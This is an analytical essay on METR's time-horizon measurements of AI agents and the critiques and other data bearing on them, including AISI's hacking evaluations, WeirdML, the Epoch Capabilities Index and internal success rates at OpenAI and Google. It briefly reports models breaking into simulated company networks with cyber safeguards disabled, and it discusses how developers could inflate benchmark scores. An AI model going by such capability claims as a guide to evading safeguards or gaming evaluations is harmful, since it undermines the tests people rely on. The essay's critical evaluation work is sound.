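*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons have reached about a working week. It attributes the figure to The Information, which gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example. A 40-hour week would be 1.7 doublings above Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, though the comparison is rough because the task sets differ. It would be 2.3 doublings below the longest tasks in TH2. At the measured pace, the best agents would reach that length in a little over eight months, so TH2 could run out of hard tasks during 2027.

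To extend the test this far, METR had to rely less on measurement, so most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. Paying several experts to spend five weeks each on one task is slow and expensive, and many would probably fail or give up.

Overestimating the length of every task by the same factor would not change the measured doubling time, but overestimating longer tasks by more would make it too short. Suppose the estimates are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 100-hour tasks. An agent family whose horizon really grew from 1 hour to 50 would then seem to have reached 100. It would have made 5.6 doublings instead of 6.6, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 4.2. Such an error would not be surprising, since people have little experience estimating how long a stranger would need for five weeks of unfamiliar work. But it would have to be much larger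 to bring the doubling time back to seven months.

Agents did worse on the costlier tasks in TH2, though their horizons on those tasks doubled at a similar rate.

### Tasks that need judgment

TH2's rapid doubling applies to work whose results METR can check. The update also included a few tasks in which success depends on judgment and the agent gets no quick feedback on its progress. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them good enough to use.

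The scores had improved, though. By Faisal's account, every model was "clearly below the bar" on this task a year earlier, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". This is consistent with the finding that none of the designs was usable, since a design can be close to acceptable and still not be worth a researcher's time. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

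According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America, the gap exists because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A program can test code or check a sum within seconds, but nobody can quickly confirm that a new research direction was a good choice. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results. He thought, however, that researchers had much more to do before they understood the problem.

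METR has too few judgment tasks to say how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are inherently hard to study and especially hard to quantify. The evidence therefore supports a gap in the level of performance between checkable work and judgment, but it gives no doubling time for judgment to compare with 3.6 months.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

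In December 2025 the LessWrong user shash42 published *How to game the METR plot*, the best-known criticism of the test for having too few tasks. During 2025 the horizons of the leading models were mostly between one and four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks of that length. Solving one more of them raises an agent's success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. If METR estimated the horizon from these tasks alone, that one success would lengthen it by about 40%.

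METR's curve also uses the shorter and longer tasks, which makes the estimate steadier but can produce odd results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR first estimated its horizon at only 59 minutes, because the model had solved none of the six tasks lasting two to four hours. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in skills that could help attackers. If so, a safety decision about one subject lowered a figure that many people read as a measure of general ability.

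A commenter found a similar distortion in the other direction for Opus 4.5, whose horizon seemed to be about four and a half months ahead of the trend. After looking at each band of task lengths separately, the commenter judged by eye that the model was one or perhaps two months ahead, and that curve fitting had produced the rest of the apparent lead.

Developers could also raise their models' time horizons deliberately. METR has published a short description of each HCAST task, so a company could create training data on the same topics or pay contractors to write it. shash42's concern is that ordinary training already targets the skills on the test, because companies want to sell agents that are good at programming and machine learning. shash42 does not accuse anyone of training on these topics to improve a METR score. METR keeps the contents of some tasks private and requires companies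 that run models for it not to retain the data. This prevents models from memorizing the answers, but companies can still train them on similar problems.

A co-author of METR's original paper replied that he disagreed with parts of the post but agreed about the tasks. He thinks their limited number and range are among the main reasons people overrate time horizons. TH1.1 and TH2 have since added longer tasks, but the companies' incentives have not changed.

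### Whether the method creates the exponential

In the same post, shash42 makes the more radical claim that METR's method would produce an exponential trend almost automatically. He recovered much the same straight line on a logarithmic scale using only each model's overall accuracy and an assumed slope of 0.7 for every model.

The reason is how METR's tasks are distributed by length. There are about 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. If a test had equal numbers of tasks at each doubling, every doubling of an agent's horizon would add about 6 percentage points to its overall score. Steady gains of a few points would then appear as exponential growth in the horizon. Real scores roughly follow this pattern. Another commenter on the post gave overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's horizon is about three times o3's, but someone who saw only the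 scores might conclude that a year of heavy investment had raised performance by only 9 points.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, gave much the same account of the cause but did not think it discredited the trend. The employee replaced the S-shaped curve with a cruder straight-line fit and still got exponential growth, so the S-shaped curve is not responsible for that result. Another commenter estimated success at each task length only from tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall shape for the curve. The intervals became wider, but the trend was similar. shash42 came to accept that the choice of curve probably didn't matter and considered the selection of tasks the greater risk.

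METR's conversion from scores to hours also depends on agents doing worse on long tasks than on short ones. Otherwise, a single horizon could not summarize their results. Horizons would have stopped rising if agents had stopped improving for a year. The spread of tasks explains why constant gains in score become a constant doubling time, but not why the gains continued.

shash42 had also suspected that the link between human time and agents' success depended on SWAA, the tasks of a few seconds. A commenter redid the calculation without them. Average success fell by 7.6 points per doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 points in the full data, so the slope hardly changed. The share of variation that human time explained fell from 83% to 51%. One of the people who built SWAA replied that any narrower range of lengths would have this effect. If every task took 47 minutes, human time would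 explain none of the variation, however well it predicted difficulty over a wider range. The reply is correct, but 51% is still the more relevant figure for someone comparing two recent models, because neither of them is likely to fail tasks of a few seconds.

### Errors in the human times

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis examines a different weakness, which is that METR treats human times as exact. Including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%, which is small next to the uncertainty from having few tasks. The horizons themselves may be off by a factor of 2.3. That is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what an agent can do today, but it matters less for forecasts because the doubling time hardly changes.

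ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the hard tasks would seem shorter than they would be for the people who timed the easy ones, because skilled people finish faster. The horizons of recent models depend on the hard tasks, so they would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

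### From human time to difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes by refitting METR's results for 26 AI models on all 228 TH1.1 tasks. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one:

log odds of success = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the human time, α is the ability of a particular AI, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, that can rise or stay flat but never fall. All the AIs share the same *f* and β. An AI's 50% horizon is the time at which β × *f* equals α, because the log odds are then zero.

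The fitted *f* is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so the same improvement in an AI lengthens its horizon more in the flat part. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling of task length in the flat part and by one unit per doubling elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, which would require an improvement of only about 0.8 units. Elsewhere, the same improvement would less than double the horizon.

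A second version of the analysis lets each task be harder or easier than is typical for its length. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to have similar results. If runs were independent, an AI's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, this happened in 83% of cases. Six runs of the same task therefore provide much less information than runs of six different tasks would.

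To check that the flexible curves were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They compared both versions with a variant of METR's method that uses one slope for all AIs. Alexander Barry had proposed this variant in a METR research note, and it usually predicts better than METR's original. Both new versions did better than the variant on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the three methods gave nearly the same curve, so the correction hardly affects the figures for 2026.

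The flat stretch is unlikely to explain the faster growth after GPT-4, even though horizons crossed it in 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's ability, α, without converting it into time. After they rescaled it to match METR's units, it agreed with METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight line effectively averages over the flat stretch, so its figures follow general ability on the test more closely than they follow time. The speed-up on METR's chart is therefore also present in the ability scores. Growth also remained fast after horizons had passed 30 minutes.

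Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they did not use release dates in their fits. They are more worried about tasks longer than a day, where difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. Another range where difficulty barely rises would let horizons jump from days to weeks with little improvement in ability, while a range where it rises steeply would make agents seem to stall even as they improved. METR's usual method cannot detect either case because it assumes a linear relationship. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever a test gains longer tasks.

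## Time horizons on other tasks and from other testers

All of these reanalyses used METR's own tasks, so they can't show whether horizons grow as fast on other kinds of work. To investigate this, METR calculated horizons in July 2025 from benchmarks that other people had built. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured horizons on hacking tasks, and WeirdML's creator has estimated them for that benchmark. Epoch AI's combined index doesn't use human times, but forecasters convert its scores into hours.

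### Nine benchmarks from other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long people take. Most of these estimates were much rougher than METR's usual timings. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had collected guesses of how long an engineer who knew the code would need. For OSWorld, in which agents operate a computer through its screen, METR took the length of human demonstrations and raised it to account for the 28% of tasks that people failed. For the mock AIME, METR divided the exam's three hours among the 15 questions, assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

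Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the score. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take people 15 minutes and half take four hours. An agent with a two-hour horizon should solve 86% of the short tasks and 35% of the long ones, so a score of about 61% implies a horizon of two hours. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave a horizon within 25% of the full method's estimate and was never off by a factor of two.

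The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's software tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, a test of using websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, agents were about two years behind on these computer-use tasks. Difficulty controlling the mouse may explain part of the lag, since inaccurate clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the OSWorld paper. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a text description of the page.

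Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows 2.3 times in two years, compared with 64 times if it doubles every four months. METR's conclusion that no field showed slower than exponential growth is correct, but it doesn't mean that every field improved quickly, because exponential growth can be slow.

A time horizon made no sense in some fields. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because questions about longer videos aren't much harder. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to the price of the job. METR also warned that researchers may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress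 soon, which would make overall progress look faster than it is.

### AISI's cyber tasks

AISI tests models before and after release and writes its own tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time at eight months in some areas, which DIGIT, a technology news site, identifies as cyber tasks. DIGIT also reports AISI's finding that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon would have risen from about two minutes to about 37 minutes, doubling every six months or less.

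AISI's cyber figures are more detailed. They come from tasks in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system, for example by working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It reports 80% horizons and normally stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

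In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Applying the same 80% success standard to METR's results over a similar period gives 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later came in well above AISI's trend, but the test could not measure by how much, because it had only six tasks of eight to 12 hours and none longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

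These figures depend heavily on the token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the best models had horizons of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour horizon is slightly longer than AISI's longest task in May, so it is partly an extrapolation. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows in proportion to the time a human takes, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. Doubling the human time therefore increases the tokens needed by about 60% to 100%, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

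Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older models did. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. The measured trend therefore depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows. METR tried to avoid this in its original tests by giving models enough compute that their results stopped improving.

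AISI's newest results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent must break into or take over. On 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. One range isn't enough to estimate a doubling time, but the result is good evidence that cyber ability kept rising after the shorter tasks had become too easy.

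### WeirdML and estimated human times

In WeirdML, models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, such as recognising a shape from scattered points, many of which are noise. Its creator couldn't afford to pay people to do the 17 tasks, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) uses four language models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach each of five scores on each task. These four models saw the task description and example programs that had reached various scores.

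By this method, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 24 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 38 hours. The horizon doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. A single exponential fitted the whole period well, with no visible speed-up in 2024, though only a few of the ten models came out before then.

The estimated horizon lengths are much less believable than their growth rate. The four models' estimates of task times sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator also estimated the times for three tasks before looking at the models' answers, and those estimates were a third of the models' for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. Adjusting all the times to match brought the horizons close to METR's. It also lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months, because it shortened the hardest tasks most and strong models'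 horizons depend on those tasks.

GPT-5 also had a shorter horizon for reaching a score of 90% or 95% than for reaching 25% or 50%, so high scores were harder for it than low scores that take humans the same time. The creator suggests that a high score may need one clever idea, while a low score on another task may only need a lot of routine code, which AI writes quickly. Errors in the estimated times could also explain part of the difference.

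### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids human times by working out the difficulty of benchmarks from the scores of the models that took them. It uses item response theory, the method from educational testing that METR's curve resembles. In its common two-parameter form, the expected score of model *i* on test *j* is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

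Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI fits these values to all the known scores at once and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an *a* of 0.1, a model with 130 points should score 27%, one with 150 points 73%, and one with 170 points 95%. The benchmark is therefore of little use for measuring still better models, but the model with 170 points would score only 50% on a test with a difficulty of 170. Because some models have been run on both tests, the index can put the tests on one scale and compare GPT-4 with a model that nobody has run on GPT-4's old benchmarks.

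Epoch AI first reported that the best ECI score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in the growth of METR's horizons, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI later used data from 1 September 2026 to estimate separate trends, and found a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. In its April report, it had found that separate trend lines for these two groups predicted later results best across the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index.

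The individual scores suggest that reasoning models were not the whole cause of the speed-up. The best score barely rose between March 2023 (GPT-4, 126.2) and February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, 126.5). A year later GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI classes as a non-reasoning model, reached 137.6. The line of 6 points a year therefore averages a flat year and a fast one, and the speed-up seems to have begun before the first reasoning models in September 2024. But the 90% interval for GPT-4 is 121 to 130, so the flat year may be partly noise.

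The September data show no second bend in 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 points in June, almost exactly on the line that began in 2024, and no model in the data had beaten it by mid-August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's ECI progress has roughly doubled since October 2025. Part of that speedup could be Anthropic catching up, because its best public model was three points behind GPT-5 at the end of September 2025 and Fable 5 held the record nine months later.

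### Converting index scores into hours

METR has not tested many recent models, so forecasters estimate their horizons from the ECI. Using models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the score, then use that line to estimate an untested model's horizon from its score. A straight line is sensible because METR's formula also treats ability as the logarithm of a time.

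From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the TH1.1 horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours while the ECI rose by 28.8 points, so the horizon doubled every 3.75 points on average. Fable 5 scored 7.5 points more than Opus 4.6. At the same rate, its estimated 50% horizon would be two doublings longer, or 48 hours.

That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The time horizon doubled with every 5.2 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, but with every 2.8 points between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. Those rates would give Fable 5 a horizon of 33 and 75 hours, respectively. The 90% interval for Fable 5's ECI score extends about three points either way, which could nearly double or nearly halve the estimate again. METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, the starting point for the estimate, is also very uncertain.

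Models with the same score can have quite different horizons. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150, but on TH1.1 Opus 4.5's horizon was about 50% longer. The index includes tests that have little to do with long software tasks, so a model can gain points without becoming a better agent. The conversion is also least reliable for horizons above 16 hours, where forecasters want it most, because METR's older tasks could not measure them and there are hardly any data to fit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, so a line fitted to the old scores needs refitting.

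Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that converted horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported from its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are a strong reason not to use a converted horizon to forecast performance in real jobs. They are weaker evidence that the conversion misjudges performance on METR's test, because they also reflect the difference between tidy test tasks and messy work.

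### Scaffolds and commercial coding tools

Most programmers use models through products such as Claude Code and Codex, whose makers design the scaffold for their own models. METR has tested both and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, originally said that METR had left these products out and so had been underestimating the best systems since mid-2025. The post was corrected after a commenter pointed out METR's earlier tests, and a METR employee confirmed them.

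The writers still found the result surprising, and they had some reason to. One commenter noted that scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, vary a lot between scaffolds, and o3's horizon had shrunk by about a sixth when METR changed its testing platform. A difference of that size could be hard to detect with so few long tasks. The products also help with things METR's tasks don't cover, such as working with a user over several sessions. The comparison therefore counters the complaint that METR's chart misses a large jump in ability, but it doesn't show that scaffolds never matter.

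The token limit can matter more, since raising it lengthened AISI's time-horizon estimate for the best models sevenfold. AISI used a simple scaffold throughout, which it acknowledges also lowers its figures.

### How independent the measures are

| Measure | Source of human times | Growth | Links with other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, TH1.1, models since 2023 | Mostly timed people; mostly estimates for the longest tasks | Doubles every 4.3 months | Runs on AISI's software |
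| AISI, cyber tasks, to February 2026 | Timed experts for over a third; estimates for the rest | Doubles every 4.7 months | Also covers hacking, one of METR's subjects |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | Language models' estimates | Doubles every 4.8 months | METR supports the benchmark |
| ECI, reasoning models | None | 14 points a year | Includes WeirdML |

The three doubling times are close, but they are not independent measurements of AI progress, because they come from many of the same models. One unusually good release can therefore raise several trends at once. Converting the ECI into hours does not further confirm METR's growth rate, because the conversion is based on METR's horizons.

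AISI provides the most useful check because it wrote its own tasks and timed its own experts. It found horizons doubling about as fast as METR did, so a peculiarity of METR's tasks or human timings is unlikely to have produced the growth. The two results could still share a cause, since both come from tasks that a program can score, which suit reinforcement learning. In METR's comparison of different fields, Tesla's driving software had the slowest growth, and its figures were the only ones that did not come from a benchmark.

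## Evidence from real work

Tesla's software is a single case from actual use, and driving has little in common with programming or research. By late 2026, more relevant evidence had come from project maintainers' reviews of agents' code, METR's trials with working developers, and the success rates OpenAI and Google published for tasks that their own researchers gave to agents. In most of this evidence, agents do much worse than their horizons on test tasks would suggest. It is harder to tell whether they are also improving more slowly, and the answer depends on how reliable they need to be.

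### How clean the test tasks are

METR's 2025 paper lists five ways in which its tasks are easier than real work. A program scores every result, so the tasks leave little room for judgment. The agent has nobody to coordinate with or compete against. It rarely has to ration anything, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them. METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task of a minute or more on them. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. On the messier half, no model of the time had a success rate above 30%.

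Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been METR's main result, because the messier half is closer to what programmers do. But the 30% ceiling applied only to the models of early 2025. An agent that solves 30% of the messier half can solve at most 65% of all the tasks, and a year later the best agents could solve nearly all of METR's updated set. Agents scored lower on the messier half, but METR found that they were improving at a similar rate on both halves. The test covered only a narrow range of messiness, though, since no task had more than half of the 16 features and many real projects have most of them.

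Witkin also objects to the way METR timed people. METR paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour, and only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so a typical tester made more money by working slowly. Each task had only about three successful attempts, mostly by professional contacts of METR's staff. About a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 task families in METR's test to the published list and found 11 with public solutions and another 10 with public tasks.

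Witkin disputes the usual reply that such errors shift every horizon by a similar factor and so leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin argues that the errors would be larger for long tasks, because a specialist might do a long task in a fraction of the time a generalist needs, while a very short task takes everyone about as long. Suppose a specialist needs one minute for a one-minute task but only two hours for a task that METR lists as ten hours. Progress from one minute to ten hours (9.2 doublings) would really be progress from one minute to two hours (6.9 doublings), and a seven-month doubling time would become a little over nine months.

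That would be a sizeable correction, but growth would still be exponential. The correction also assumes that short tasks have a fixed minimum time, which is doubtful because METR's maintainers were far quicker than contractors even on a five-minute repair. Memorised solutions could make the trend too steep if newer models had seen more of them, but AISI found a similar growth rate on its own cyber tasks, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind. Witkin's criticism of the horizons themselves is mostly sound, but the conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the chart goes too far.

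### When people judge the finished work

Automatic tests check whether code works, but a software project's maintainers also care whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to use as it stood. They estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish code that had passed, about a third of the time the whole job would have taken.

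In a 2026 follow-up, METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review agents' changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted. After adjusting for this, METR still estimated the agents' rejection rate at around half. But the agents had only one try, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and send a revised version.

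A correction of this size can't be applied directly to a time horizon, because its effect depends on how often maintainers reject working changes at each task length. If they rejected exactly half at every length, an agent's real success rate could never rise above 50%, and the agent would have no 50% horizon. They probably reject small changes less often than large ones, so a shorter horizon would remain.

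In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and human judges again decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3% for that model at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

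The rise in the score from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents improve only where a program can check the answer. On METR's logistic curve, with its typical slope of 0.6, that rise corresponds to 5.5 doublings of the horizon, or one about every ten weeks, which is faster than METR's own trend. The conversion is crude, because an agent may fail a design project for reasons unrelated to its length, such as being unable to produce the right kind of file. Fixing one such weakness could raise the score a lot at once. The projects also come with a written brief and need little knowledge of the client's business, which makes them more like METR's tasks than like a permanent job.

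### Trials with working developers

A horizon describes what an agent can do alone, but most programmers work alongside one. To measure how AI affects their speed, METR ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

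The trial tested tools from early 2025, when the best agents already had horizons of about an hour on METR's tests. The developers knew their projects very well, so they were quick without help, and they lost time writing instructions, waiting and correcting the results. The trial is good evidence that an agent with a long horizon doesn't necessarily save an expert time, but the tools it tested are now very old.

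In newer data from METR's February 2026 progress report, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took only 4% less. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become much more useful, but it also kept the tasks where AI helped most out of the data.

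The first trial is a reason to be cautious about self-reported productivity. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That shows how highly they value the agents, but not how much the agents speed up their research. Interviewees also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment.

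### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) is the most detailed record of agents at work. It covers research tasks that the company's staff delegated to coding agents, and it counts a task as a success only if nobody had to step in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

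OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need, without timing anyone. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, as well as data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It had described this method in September, in an earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) covering January to July, and changed it somewhat for the November comparison.

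Each of these choices could shift the result. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate, because open-ended work is the hardest to classify and agents tend to be worse at it. The estimated times may also be far from correct, as language models' estimates for WeirdML probably were. But the rule against human help makes the agents look less useful than they are. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A count that included tasks completed with some help would therefore be more than twice as high for tasks of that length.

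Results also varied widely by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. Task length alone doesn't predict very well whether an agent will finish a task.

This variation also affects the trend, because the average success rate can rise without any agent getting better. If researchers delegated only those two kinds of work, the average would be 41% when monitoring made up 30% of the tasks and 57% when it made up 60%. A shift of this kind probably happened to some extent, since the September report shows a marked increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help between January and August. Researchers also posted less often in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels. Several teams that held help sessions noticed falling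 attendance, and one of them ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

But delegation can also change in ways that hide progress. As people come to trust agents, they hand over harder tasks, including harder tasks of the same length. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who had asked it to do a task that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Those users were outside OpenAI, but its researchers presumably changed their habits too. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate changes in ability. To isolate them, OpenAI would have to give old and new agents the same sample of delegated tasks.

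In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If success keeps falling with task length as it does between the two October bands, agents would finish about one in six 24-hour tasks, or three working days of work, without help. The announcement isn't necessarily wrong, because an intern who works under direction gets help, but at that rate agents would be too unreliable for most people to leave them to do such tasks alone.

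### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Google has published comparable internal figures in the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which describes the model and its test results. Naam gets the ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, both at 80% success, by comparing these figures with the horizon estimated from the matching model's ECI score. Naam also compares them with the best ECI score as of 1 September, which converts to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

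Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives the internal horizons, about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. It is possible to check the OpenAI figure roughly with METR's formula. Take the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones. In October the log odds of success were −0.16 and −0.62, so they fell by 0.46 for one doubling of length. The 50% horizon is then 0.16/0.46, or 0.35 doublings, below 2.8 hours. The 80% horizon is another 1.386/0.46, or 3.0 doublings, below that. The same steps work for March:

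| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute figure is close enough to Naam's 12 minutes, given that it is extrapolated from only two bands, both far above it.

On benchmarks, the ratio of 33 implies an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model, which seems about right. The newest METR tests reportedly put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. If that is the 50% horizon, an 80% horizon four to six times shorter would be 7 to 10 hours. The 26.7-hour figure looks too high. By the same rule, it would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, but a direct conversion for Claude Fable 5, which held the ECI record at the time, gives 33 to 75 hours. The larger ratios also compare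 the best model from any company with the models OpenAI's and Google's own staff were using, so only the ratios of 33 and 41 merit serious debate.

### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections that Naam lists from readers is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. This objection applies somewhat to the ratio of 133 but much less to the ratio of 33, because METR's own tests of Astra give about the same result without the ECI.

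Anthropic may also be far ahead, in which case figures from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents do at work. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and the ratings come partly from Claude. The measure isn't a success rate, so nobody can convert it into a horizon and compare it with OpenAI's. METR's outside review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), did not fill the gap. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam objects strongly to this and wants Anthropic to publish what OpenAI has published.

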